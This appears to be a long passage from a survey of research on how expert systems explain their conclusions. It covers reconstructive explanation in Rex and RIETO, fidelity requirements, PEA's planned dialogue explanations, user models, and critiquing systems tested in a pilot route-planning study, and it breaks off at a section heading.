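Wick and Thompson, with Cécile Paris, had already distinguished the line of reasoning, the steps by which a system reaches its answer, from the line of explanation, the steps it presents to the user. MYCIN's line of explanation was always a selection of steps from its line of reasoning. In a reconstructive explanation, a separate process builds the line of explanation after the system has reached its answer, so the explanation may include steps that the system never took.

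Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defended this separation by comparing it to how people explain. Experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they combine the fragments they do remember with other knowledge, such as what they once read in a textbook. Wick suggested that this freedom may be partly why human explanations are so good.

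The comparison shows that people can explain an answer well without a full record of how they reached it, but not that they report their reasoning correctly. Clancey's group had guarded against the risk that their own physician would misreport their reasoning. People also have to reconstruct how they reached an answer, whereas an expert system can keep a complete record.

Wick also argued, more practically, that a program may use a strategy too complicated for its users to follow. He proposed that an explainer could then show them a different, more understandable way to reach the same solution.

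### From clues to text

Rex left the expert system itself unchanged. Two later accounts describe what it added, one by Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, and the other by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*. Together they give this sequence:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
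2. A filter decides which of these clues to pass on.
3. An explanation module searches its own knowledge of the field for a path from the data of the case to the conclusion. This knowledge consists largely of causes and effects, and is separate from the expert system's rules.
4. Another module turns the path into English.

The search in the third step differs from diagnosis because the conclusion is already fixed. The module only has to find a plausible route to that conclusion, not choose between rival ones.

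A car fault makes a simple illustration. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, imagines a program that blames a clogged fuel filter for a dead engine, and compares a trace of its rules with an explanation drawn from a causal model. An explainer built like Rex could produce something close to the second:

| | Rule trace | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The user reported that the engine spluttered. | The engine spluttered and then died. |
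| Connecting step | A rule says that if an engine splutters, the filter may be at fault. | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine runs short of fuel. |
| Conclusion | The filter is clogged. | The filter is clogged. |

The program's rule doesn't mention petrol or the carburettor. The explainer adds both from its own causal knowledge. A driver who reads the reconstruction learns how the fault would stop the engine and could ask a mechanic to check whether petrol is getting through.

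### Explaining a plan without its trace

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) took the idea further with RIETO, a program that explained plans without using any trace of the reasoning behind them. A lathe rotates a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a production plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed and feed for each. RIETO needed only the description of the job, the finished plan and the knowledge base, so it could also explain a plan that a human expert had written.

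RIETO's knowledge base held formal rules together with notes in ordinary language that the developers had collected from textbooks, past cases and experts. The notes included reasons for the rules. One rule limits speed and feed in rough cuts of cast iron, for example, and the attached reason is that the tool would otherwise wear quickly. When a user asked why the plan gave a setting a certain value, RIETO chose a rule by four tests:

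- The rule had to draw a conclusion about that setting.
- Its conditions had to hold for the job.
- Its conclusion had to agree with the plan, including any other settings the rule mentioned.
- Among the rules that remained, RIETO preferred the one that fitted the case most specifically.

In the sample session, the user selected a cutting insert of size 15 and clicked "Why?". RIETO answered with a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asked why the rule was valid. When the user asked where it came from, RIETO gave the title of a basic textbook on lathing. Kühn and Birk included sources because professionals often rely on them when they argue with each other. They left out HOW questions because RIETO had no access to the steps that produced the plan.

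MYCIN explained a rejected answer by citing the failed condition in a rule. RIETO instead let the user ask "Why not?" about a different value, then displayed the rules that favoured the plan, those that favoured the alternative, and those consistent with both. If every applicable argument favoured the alternative, RIETO reported that the alternative was better.

### A convincing account of a wrong answer

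Suppose the car's real fault is a failing fuel pump, which also starves the carburettor. The explanation about the filter would still fit the symptoms and read just as well. Or suppose the program diagnosed a filter fault only because of a crude rule that cars of this model usually have filter trouble. The reconstruction would replace that rule with a plausible causal chain, so the driver would not know to expect the same diagnosis for the next car of that model. Similar doubts now arise about language models' accounts of themselves.

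Kühn and Birk themselves asked whether a reconstruction deceives the user if nothing guarantees that the program applied the displayed knowledge, or will apply it next time. They accepted this objection for developers, who need a trace to verify that a system works correctly. But they thought that end users mainly need to judge accurately how good the answer is.

Kühn and Birk compare three solutions: the one that works best in practice, the one the program proposes, and the one the explainer can argue for most strongly. Users suffer if the program's solution or the explainer's is far from the best one. They think the distance between the program's solution and the explainer's matters less. They expected the explainer's solution to be the better of the two, because the explainer examines one setting at a time and can use everything relevant, whereas the planner may have to ignore some knowledge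 to finish a plan at all.

That expectation is plausible, but they did not test it, and RIETO's design partly works against it. The third test favours the existing plan, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge. If one applicable rule supports the plan's value and three others favour a different value, the answer to "Why?" includes only the supporting rule. RIETO reports that a value cannot be justified only if no applicable rule supports it. The user can find the other three rules by asking "Why not?" or by requesting everything the system knows about the setting, but has little reason to do so without already suspecting a mistake. The planner and RIETO also share a knowledge base, so a false rule could both produce a bad plan and appear to justify it.

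Wick hoped reconstruction might improve the reasoning as well as explain it. An expert system could use the explainer to work out how a hypothesis might have arisen, and give more weight to hypotheses that several methods supported. Trying to justify a rule the system had learned from experience might also reveal exceptions to that rule.

How much confidence a successful reconstruction deserves depends on how often the explainer also succeeds with wrong answers. Take a program that is right 85% of the time, and suppose that the explainer finds a plausible path for 95% of its right answers (the figures are invented). If it also finds a path for 80% of the wrong ones, the chance that an explained answer is right is:

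(0.85 × 0.95) / (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 87.1%

The explanation adds about two percentage points. If the explainer found a path for only 20% of wrong answers, the figure would be 96.4%. An explainer that starts from the conclusion and looks for support may well be closer to the two-point case, particularly in fields like car repair, where several faults cause the same symptoms.

Rex offered a way to limit the separation. As Kühn and Birk describe it, its designers could specify how closely an explanation should follow the trace, to suit different audiences. The filter could have controlled this, since passing on more clues would make the explanation module account for more of what the program did. Adjustable coupling is a sensible safeguard, but it protects only readers who know which setting was used, because a loosely coupled explanation looks the same as a faithful one. Wick and Thompson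 also continued to define explanation as a description of a system's operation, a definition that Kühn and Birk thought misleading for reconstructions.

### Fidelity against other requirements

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) set out nine requirements based on studies of human explanation and their work on the EES framework. The first is fidelity. To ensure it, they wrote, the explanation program must build its text directly from the knowledge used to solve the problem. Two others are that the program draw on several kinds of knowledge and organise its text as people do. The table compares the methods on these three requirements and on the work each method demands of developers.

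| | Rule trace (MYCIN) | Recorded justification (XPLAIN, EES) | Reconstruction (Rex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | reports the rules the program applied | reports how a program writer derived the code | keeps the conclusion, but the steps may differ |
| Knowledge it can use | rules and the facts of the case | also the facts and principles behind the code | also knowledge that developers add only for explanation |
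| Organisation | follows the chain of rules | largely follows the division of goals into smaller ones | free to follow whatever order suits the reader |
| Extra work | little, once developers have written the rules | formalising the design knowledge before building the system | building a second body of knowledge and a program to search it |

Rex gives up fidelity to do better on the next two requirements. RIETO is harder to place because it takes its text from the same knowledge base as the planner, as Moore and Paris ask, but may cite a rule that the planner never applied. To be faithful, an explainer therefore needs a record of which parts of the knowledge base the program used, as well as access to the knowledge base itself.

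The drawbacks in the last row mattered in practice. Barzilay and colleagues observed that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like EES, perhaps because writing abstract knowledge seemed like a burden unrelated to getting the system to solve problems. Rex spares developers that burden, but Barzilay and colleagues objected that it repeats much of the expert system's work, such as finding causal chains. The expert system's rules and Rex's causal links can also become inconsistent, as code and canned text can.

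Barzilay and colleagues tried a compromise in the Security Assistant, which recommended ways to protect computer systems. A communication specialist designed a second, simpler model of the field for explanations, and the expert system filled it in while reasoning, without a separate search afterwards. In one example, the program recommended a security measure at a site called Ramstein because it would prevent illegal local logins. Such a login could give system access to an intruder, who could then modify a data file and substitute false data.

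This ties the explanation to the particular run, but the simpler model still loses information. The expert system had a relation for the attacks likely on a given asset at a given location, and the explanation model had no equivalent. A reader at Ramstein would learn how an attack could happen, but not which attacks the program had identified as likely there.

None of this work settles whether users do better with reconstructions. Wick reports that researchers argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a primary task of an expert system, and that most participants in 1993 accepted that it was. This shows that opinion changed among specialists, but it doesn't measure the effect on users. Practice also lagged behind the research. Lacave and Diez wrote in 2004 that most expert systems then in use gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

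### Learning, checking and auditing

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list teaching as one function of an explanation, and a reconstruction suits that function well. A student who wants to know how a clogged filter stops an engine can learn just as well from a true causal explanation, even if the program reached its diagnosis in another way.

A reconstructed explanation is less dependable for checking an answer. Southwick warned that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it, and he proposed judging explanations by whether users can act on the conclusion or refute it. Some reconstructions pass this test. The explanation that blames the filter implies that petrol is not reaching the carburettor, so a mechanic who finds plenty of petrol there can reject it. But a faulty fuel pump would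 also leave the carburettor dry, and the mechanic would need to know that too. An explainer would provide a much better check if it also listed the other causes of the same symptoms and the observations that would separate them, instead of only defending the program's choice.

A reconstruction is unsuitable for auditing the system. An auditor wants to know which rules the program applied, what it ignored and whether it will make the same mistake again. A trace would include the crude rule about the car's model, with a number for locating it, but a loosely coupled reconstruction would omit the rule because it makes a poor explanation. If the explainer finds no path to an answer, a developer may realize that something is wrong, but still needs the trace to find the fault.

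## Explanation as dialogue in the Program Enhancement Advisor

Telling a driver that a clogged filter starves the carburettor is little help if the driver doesn't know what a carburettor does. A mechanic would notice the driver's confusion and explain the problem another way. Johanna Moore, who worked on the EES framework with Swartout and Paris, wanted expert systems to do the same. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989), Moore and Swartout argued that explaining requires a dialogue, and that the expert systems of the time could not take part in one. They proposed a reactive approach, in which the user's response to one explanation guides the next.

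### What human advisers do

In 1980 Alty and Coombs published two studies of the advisers who helped people use university computers. According to Woods's summary, the adviser controlled the encounters that went badly. The adviser asked for particular facts, thought them over and offered a solution, but explained little about how they had reached it. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the one the user had.

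Suppose a researcher asks for more disk space and the adviser arranges it. If the researcher's program saves a new copy of a file every time it runs, the extra space will soon fill up too. The adviser would have found the real problem by asking a few questions about why the disk was full.

In the more successful encounters, an experienced computer user with a task to finish consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control of the conversation, worked out together which facts mattered, and explored each other's subjects to define the problem better. Woods likened the unsuccessful encounters to consultations controlled by a machine. His summary doesn't include the number of advisers or sessions. The users' existing knowledge of computers may also explain part of the success, so the studies are weaker evidence about what beginners would gain from shared control.

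Woods also cites *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems* (Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber, 1982), which treats expert advice as a negotiation. The person seeking advice and the expert have to agree on the problem as well as the solution. On this view, a program that delivers a single finished answer and explanation leaves out much of an adviser's work.

### A student's questions about C

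Moore and her colleagues collected their own examples of advice from electronic conversations between computer users and operators, from sessions in which programmers used a mock advisory program, and from tape recordings of first-year computing students talking to teaching assistants (Moore and Paris 1993, *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*).

In one recording, a student cannot write a C procedure that swaps two values. The assistant tells him to write one that takes the addresses of the two variables. He replies that he did, and shows her his code. She points to the line that calls the procedure and tells him he has to pass the addresses there too. He asks why, and then asks, "How come?"

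The assistant explains that C is "call-by-value", which means that a procedure works on its own copy of whatever the program passes to it. The student asks what call-by-value is, although the assistant has just defined it. This time she gives an example in which a variable V holds 3, and a procedure copies that value into A and adds 1, so A becomes 4 while V stays 3. The student understands and asks how anyone could ever write a swap. The assistant begins her reply with almost the same instruction as her first answer, and the student accepts it after she adds some detail about addresses.

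The first answer was correct, but the assistant had misjudged what the student knew, and she could only discover this from his questions. She also had to remember what she had already said, or she might have repeated the definition that had just failed. Moore and Paris think she was right to begin with a definition. It covers many cases in a few words, whereas a student who sees only examples has to work out the general rule from them.

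### How the program planned its text

The Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA) was an expert system, built with EES, that recommended improvements to the style of Common Lisp programs. It did not analyze what a program was for. At the start of a session, it prompted the user to choose which characteristics of the program to improve.

In Moore and Paris's example, the user chose readability and maintainability. PEA recommended replacing (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1). Both give X the value 1, but PEA explained that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any generalised variable. It then defined a generalised variable as a storage location that an access function can name. An access function picks out part of a larger structure, such as the first item in a list.

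PEA planned its explanations to achieve a communicative goal, meaning a particular change in the user's beliefs or intentions. The planner searched a library of operators for ways to achieve the goal. Each operator listed the goal it served, the conditions for using it, and the subgoals it required. If several were suitable, the planner chose among them based on its model of the user, the conversation so far, and whether each operator depended on an assumption. It kept breaking goals into subgoals until it reached single acts, such as informing or recommending, which another program turned into English.

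For the advice about SETQ, the plan developed as follows:

1. The starting goal was for the user to intend to replace SETQ with SETF.
2. The planner divided this into recommending the change and persuading the user to make it.
3. To persuade the user, it looked for a reason connected with maintainability, which the user had asked for.
4. It decided to contrast the two commands. The knowledge base contained many differences between them, and the planner selected the one relevant to maintainability, which was how generally each command could be used.
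5. The contrast introduced the term "generalised variable". The user model indicated that this user did not know it, so the planner added the goal of explaining it.

Doctors and teachers also define terms in passing. In another of Moore and Paris's transcripts, a doctor discussing migraine recommends taking something "prophylactically" and immediately explains that this means preventing the headache before it starts.

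PEA saved the completed plan in a history of the dialogue. It also saved the other strategies it could have chosen and its assumptions about what the user knew (Moore and Paris 1991).

### Why the program recorded its purposes

Many earlier text generators used schemas, which are standard outlines for a text. A schema for describing an object might give its class, then its attributes, then an example. Moore and Paris show that a schema could also have produced PEA's advice about SETQ. But it would have recorded only that a contrast follows the recommendation, not that the contrast was there to persuade the user.

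Swartout had made a similar objection to the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor, whose code performed each step but did not include the reason for it. A program cannot reliably infer a sentence's purpose from the finished text, because the same kind of sentence can serve several purposes. For example, a contrast can persuade someone to replace one command with another, define a new term, or help someone tell two objects apart.

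Moore and Paris illustrate the consequences with an imaginary program that helps a user take a device apart. The program tells the user to remove the cover with the Phillips screwdriver, which is in the top drawer of the toolbox. It then asks whether the user has the screwdriver, and the user answers no.

If the program has recorded only that its third sentence gave a circumstance of the screwdriver, it can look for other circumstances, such as when somebody bought it. If it has recorded that the sentence was meant to help the user identify the tool, it can try another way, such as describing the yellow handle and cone-shaped head.

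This recovery still depends on a guess, because the recorded purpose shows what the sentence failed to achieve but not why it failed. Moore and Paris note that "no" could also mean the toolbox has no such screwdriver, but they assume for their example that the user can't recognise it. A better description of the handle wouldn't help if the screwdriver were missing.

### Answering "why?" and "huh?"

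A programmer might reasonably type "Why?" in response to PEA's advice about SETQ. The advice leaves out maintainability, which was the planner's reason for the contrast, and SETQ already works for X because X is a simple variable.

The programmer may be asking why the change is worth making, or why SETQ works only with simple variables. Rochowiak, in *Simple Explanations and Reasoning*, gives a similar example, "Why did part-234 fail?" The user may be asking why the system inferred a failure, why this part failed instead of another, or why it failed instead of continuing to work. Rochowiak proposed having the user refine the question by stating the contrast.

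PEA could use its saved plan to narrow down what the programmer might be asking. The plan contained the goals behind the last explanation, and PEA could work out from it what was prominent at each point. If the programmer was asking why they should make the change, the plan also supplied the missing link between the change and maintainability. MYCIN's WHY, by contrast, always moved up to the rule or goal above the current one.

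*Responding to “HUH?”* (Moore, 1989) addresses vaguely worded questions such as "Huh?", which give the program even less information about what the user didn't understand. In the SETQ example, the definition of a generalised variable is an obvious place to look for the confusion, because the planner had added it to fill a gap in the user's knowledge. Repeating the definition would be unlikely to help, but the program could give an example of a generalised variable, as the teaching assistant did. One example is the first item in a list, which SETF can change but SETQ cannot.

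Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, later let users point to the part of an explanation they wanted to ask about. This avoided many of the difficulties of working out what users' words referred to, but the program still needed a record of the selected text's purpose, so it again relied on the saved plan. Mittal and Moore (1995), in *Dynamic Generation of Follow up Question Menus*, applied the idea to patient education. When a patient clicked on part of the text, the system produced a menu of further questions. Such menus remove some of the ambiguity, but only if they include the question the patient wants to ask.

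*Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system that let users interrupt an explanation, dealt with the interruption, and then resumed. A user who didn't understand the first step of a long explanation could therefore ask about it right away instead of waiting until the end.

### Fitting an explanation to the user in advance

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to choose the right level of detail from the start. They report that MYCIN's users seldom adjusted it by adding a number to WHY.

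Users of the experimental program rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the developers rated each medical concept for complexity and importance. When the program explained a chain of causes, it always included the two ends. It included a concept in between if the concept's complexity was equal to the user's expertise or up to two points above it, or if its importance was at least two points above the user's expertise. Typing MORE DETAIL raised the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

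Their example is how hyperparathyroidism, in which the parathyroid glands are overactive, leads to kidney stones. The table lists the causal chain in order and shows which concepts the program mentioned:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
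| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

For a user with an expertise of 6, high blood calcium is too simple for the normal range, and the program mentioned it only because of its importance. By the same rules, a user with an expertise of 7 would not see it, because its importance of 8 is only one point above their expertise. They would read about cyclic AMP, osteoclasts and urinary calcium, with no mention of the blood calcium that connects them.

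The developers also rated the complexity of the rules that joined the concepts. If a rule was too complex for the user, the program added a short stored explanation of how the rule worked.

Some rules went from an effect back to a possible cause. One treated bilirubin, a pigment, in the fluid around a fetus as evidence that the fetus's red blood cells were breaking down. The program first explained how the breakdown leads to bilirubin in the fluid. It then warned that inferring the breakdown from the bilirubin was less certain, because the bilirubin can also come from the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

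### What a user model cannot settle

A user model can prevent some misunderstandings, but a single rating of expertise is too coarse to prevent many. A kidney specialist may know a lot about urinary calcium but little about osteoclasts. The student in the recording had accepted that his procedure should take addresses but did not understand what C does when a program calls a procedure. An overall rating of his skill in C would not have revealed that gap.

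Wallis and Shortliffe knew their model was incomplete. They wrote that a program should ideally keep separate ratings for different subjects and correct its model when the user asks about something it had assumed they knew. But they concentrated on choosing the level of detail and set dialogue and correction aside. *The need for user models in generating expert system explanation* (Kass and Finin, 1988) describes GUMAC, a system with rules for learning what the user believes.

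Better models still make mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about whether a user knows a concept, and an explanation depends on five concepts. If the errors are independent, the model will be right about all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even at 98% accuracy per concept, about one explanation in ten would contain at least one such error. Some errors would only add a needless definition, but others would leave the user unable to follow the explanation.

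Moore and Paris cite Sparck Jones (1989), who questioned whether a program could acquire a detailed model of a user's beliefs, check that it was correct, or use it efficiently. PEA also used a user model, but it could use its saved plan to recover when the model was wrong. If the planner had assumed that the user knew what a generalised variable was, and the user then asked what it was, the program could find that assumption in the plan.

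Follow-up questions can also correct a wrong guess about what the user wants. A physician who asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones may want to teach a student, choose a test or question the diagnosis. Each purpose calls for a different answer, even if the physician's knowledge is the same.

### How far the evidence goes

PEA showed that a program could plan an explanation, keep the plan and use it to answer questions about that explanation. Its answers came from the knowledge the expert system used to solve problems. There is no guarantee that a language model's answer to a follow-up question comes from the knowledge it used to solve the original problem.

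But PEA's subject was narrow. Twelve kinds of statement about the user's mental state were enough for the questions it handled, and Moore and Paris did not yet know whether they would be enough elsewhere. In 1991 they reported some early evidence that the approach could transfer. They had reused a considerable number of operators, though they gave no count, in systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for advising physicians in cardiac intensive care. They expected some fields to need their own strategies.

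The developers also had to write the operators by hand after studying human explanations. In *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, a favourable review of Moore's book on the system, Cawsey (1995) found that some of the text plans and representations of the user seemed "ad hoc". She also questioned whether human conversation is the right model for a computer's explanations. The book did not evaluate the system and investigated users' needs only to a limited extent. Cawsey, who worked on similar programs, acknowledged that most of the field shared this weakness and called for studies comparing explanations that adapt to the user with ones that don't. Researchers still study human dialogue as a model, as Berman (2026) does in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a dissertation on explainable AI.

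PEA's treatment of disagreement also falls short of the negotiation that Pollack and colleagues described. In Moore and Paris's account, if the contrast between SETQ and SETF fails to persuade the user, the program should try another method, such as citing experts or invoking authority. But the user may have a good reason to refuse. For example, their team might use SETQ for every simple variable so that readers can easily tell which kind of assignment it is. Since the user had asked for readability as well as maintainability, a good adviser would treat this objection as new information about the problem and reconsider the recommendation.

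## Systems that criticise the user's own plan

PEA gave advice about code that its user had already written. A critiquing system does the same with decisions. The person proposes a plan, and the program then comments on omissions, risks and alternatives. Woods had complained that machine experts leave their users to collect data and filter solutions. People who use a critiquing system instead work out a solution themselves, so they already have reasons to weigh against the program's. This order is reversed when a language model proposes a plan and a person approves it.

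Critiquing also reduces how much the program has to explain. If a physician proposes three drugs and the program agrees with two, it only needs to discuss the third. A full rule trace would cover all three and leave the physician to find the disputed step. But unlike a rule trace, a critiquing program has to compare the user's plan with the alternatives and decide which differences are worth mentioning.

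### ATTENDING and the risks of an anaesthetic

Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that criticised a physician's plan for anaesthetising a patient. It was then being used experimentally to teach physicians training in anaesthesia. Miller objected that programs which simulate a physician's decisions in effect tell physicians how to practise medicine. He thought that commenting on the physician's own plan had potential social, medical and legal advantages.

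Anaesthetists often have several acceptable techniques, each with its own dangers, so a plan can differ from the one a program would select without being wrong. ATTENDING's main task was therefore to identify, assess and discuss a plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. It examined the physician's choices in light of the patient's medical problems, compared them with alternatives, and wrote its comments in ordinary prose.

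In a hypothetical example of such a trade-off, a patient needs urgent surgery, has recently eaten, and has a high level of potassium in the blood. The anaesthetist plans to use succinylcholine, a drug that relaxes the muscles quickly so that a breathing tube can go in. Speed matters because food from the stomach could enter the lungs before the tube is in place. But succinylcholine also raises potassium, which could cause a dangerous heart rhythm in this patient. A slower relaxant would avoid the rise in potassium but leave the lungs unprotected for longer.

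A useful comment would cover both risks. If the program only warned about potassium, the anaesthetist might switch drugs and expose the patient to the other danger. A bare recommendation of the slower drug would leave the anaesthetist to work out why the program advised against succinylcholine and whether the advice accounted for the recent meal.

### Turning ONCOCIN into a critic

ONCOCIN, another Stanford program, helped physicians give chemotherapy according to the protocols of cancer trials. It originally recommended a treatment, which the physician could accept or change. Physicians found it irritating to override the program when they disagreed with it only slightly. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore adapted it so that the physician entered a treatment first, and the program explained any significant differences from the treatment it would have recommended.

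ONCOCIN still worked out a complete treatment of its own, unlike a critic that only looks for dangers in the user's plan. It then compared its treatment with the user's plan level by level, from general decisions, such as whether to treat the patient at all that day, to the dose of each drug. This order matters because one general disagreement can produce many specific ones.

Suppose the program would give 100 mg of one drug and 50 mg of another. If the physician orders 98 mg and 25 mg, the first difference is probably too small to mention, but the second may need a comment. If the physician instead postpones treatment for a week, both doses differ from the program's, but the program should explain why it would treat the patient now rather than comment on each dose.

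Deciding which differences are significant requires medical judgement. A difference of 2% may be harmless for one drug and important for another, and no general method of comparing plans can supply that knowledge. A physician who doubted the rule behind a comment would also need the kind of justification XPLAIN provided.

This kind of critiquing suits a narrow, well-documented subject such as a trial protocol. It is probably less reliable on cases that the program's knowledge does not cover.

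### When the computer suggests a route first

Asking people to plan first takes effort, so it needs to bring some benefit. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how a computer's suggestions affect the plans people choose. They recruited 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and asked them to reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

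- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival times and recommended altitudes.
- In the second version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these features, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

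None of the versions criticised the pilot's route, so the experiment did not test critiquing. It does give evidence on whether people think differently when they have to plan first.

In the first case, thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of them. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots chose its suggestion, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, while six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant.

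Layton and colleagues trace the difference to how pilots drew their routes. Pilots who sketched their routes leg by leg had to zoom in on a point where they could either turn towards the destination or continue north. There they saw how close the direct route came to the forecast storm, and some asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, where this choice was much less obvious. The sketching pilots thought more about uncertainty but did not necessarily choose better routes, since all the chosen routes were reasonable.

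In the second case, sketching led to worse results. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could go north of a storm with a tailwind or south of it against a headwind. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. In the other two groups, 19 of the 20 pilots went north. The computer searched possible routes better than people could by hand. A critic that responded only to dangerous plans would not have given these pilots that help.

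### A poor suggestion and how pilots came to accept it

The experimenters designed the third case so that the computer would give bad advice. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The route met the computer's limits of no turbulence and no precipitation because the program treated the forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. A western route was better, despite some moderate turbulence near the end.

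One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three in the second group and four in the automatic group. Layton and colleagues conclude that the design induced 40% of the pilots in the automatic group to choose a poor plan. That overstates the effect, since one sketching pilot chose the same route without any suggestion. The paper also reports no significance test for the difference between the sketching and automatic groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, so the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

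Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one general kind of route, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the second group. The pilots who accepted the bad suggestion had therefore not simply trusted the computer.

One of them, whom the paper calls A9, first compared the computer's suggested route with the original flight plan. He then sketched a western route, checked it for turbulence and rejected it because a moderate amount was forecast for the last third of the flight. He returned to the computer's eastern route without checking the uncertain weather around it as closely. After the session, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

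Several pilots in this group similarly used a single criterion to eliminate their own alternative, which left the computer's suggestion. A longer justification of the eastern route might have made matters worse, because it would have repeated that the route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. These pilots needed a comparison of both routes that included how wrong the forecast might be.

Planning first did not always prevent the mistake either. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route decided only which point to fly to next, and each choice took him farther east. He never compared the two complete routes, and he too said afterwards that the western one was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

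Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) observe in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that designers usually try to protect users from a program's mistakes by keeping a person "in the loop". The pilots in the automatic group were in the loop and used tools to explore other routes, but the early suggestion still affected which evidence they examined and which plan they fell back on.

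### Differences that are not errors

The last case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no clearly right answer. A northern route around an isolated storm was slightly faster, but the storm was moving in that direction. A southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, 17 went north, and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues thought the pilots might differ in their training, their understanding of the weather, or how they weighed safety against cost, but could not tell which.

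A critic that treated its own northern route as correct would object to the southern one every time, which wouldn't help a pilot who had already decided to accept three extra minutes to stay clear of the storm. If the critic instead stated the extra time and fuel and mentioned the storm's direction, the pilot could check the trade-off without having a preference presented as a mistake. Miller wanted something close to this from ATTENDING.

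### Work, nagging and silence

Users of a critic have to produce a plan before getting any help. Experienced physicians do this anyway, but a beginner may not know where to start, and someone dealing with an emergency may not have time. Two of the sketching pilots each made six attempts at a route in the third case. If entering a plan takes longer than carrying it out, people will probably avoid the program or enter only the parts it requires.

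A critic can also comment too often. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 plans in a hypothetical set contain a serious error. A sensitive critic catches 80 of these but also objects to 270 of the 900 sound plans, so only 23% of its objections concern a serious error. If its developers raise the threshold for commenting, it might catch 60 errors and object to 45 sound plans. That would raise the share to 57%, but the critic would miss 20 more errors. The better setting depends on how much harm an error does and how soon people stop reading comments that are usually unimportant.

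Errors outside the critic's knowledge are harder to deal with, because users may take a lack of criticism as approval. If a developer turned the flight planner into a critic without changing its weather knowledge, it would raise no objection to the dangerous eastern route in the Texas case, because that route met the planner's limits. It would object to the turbulence on the western route, and a pilot who had planned to fly west might switch to the more dangerous route. Asking the pilot to plan first would not prevent this if the pilot then gave the objection too much weight.

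Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route of each general kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, so that the pilot would have to examine the evidence to choose between them. They also proposed a warning when a route passed too close to a developing storm. They acknowledged that people might fixate on the displayed options and miss a better one, and that designers have to predict users' errors before they can guard against them.

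The researchers' own experience shows how difficult such predictions are. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would affect the first case. Like the pilots with automatic suggestions, they had overlooked that the storm might move. A critic designed at that stage could easily have lacked the warning that the sketching pilots worked out for themselves. It could at least have reported what it had and had not checked, for example that a route avoided the forecast storms but that it had not considered errors in the forecast. A pilot would then know which part of the plan still needed checking.

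## Experiments comparing traces, justifications and strategies

Layton and colleagues tested their flight planner on pilots, but the developers of NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and PEA mostly supported their claims about explanation with sample output. Dhaliwal (1993), in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, objected that people had assumed since MYCIN that expert systems must provide explanations. Dhaliwal saw no evidence that users read the explanations or benefited from them.

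Researchers who set out to find such evidence had to decide what to measure. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, listed four kinds of effect: on the use of explanations, on learning, on perceptions of the system, and on judgement. The perception that matters most here is whether users accept the advice, which leaves four outcomes to keep apart:

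- use, or whether people read the explanation at all
- acceptance, or whether they come to believe the advice
- learning, or whether they do better on later problems, including without the program
- correct decisions, or whether their final answers are right more often

These outcomes can come apart. An auditor might read an explanation, accept the program's conclusion, learn nothing and be wrong.

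### What changed auditors' beliefs

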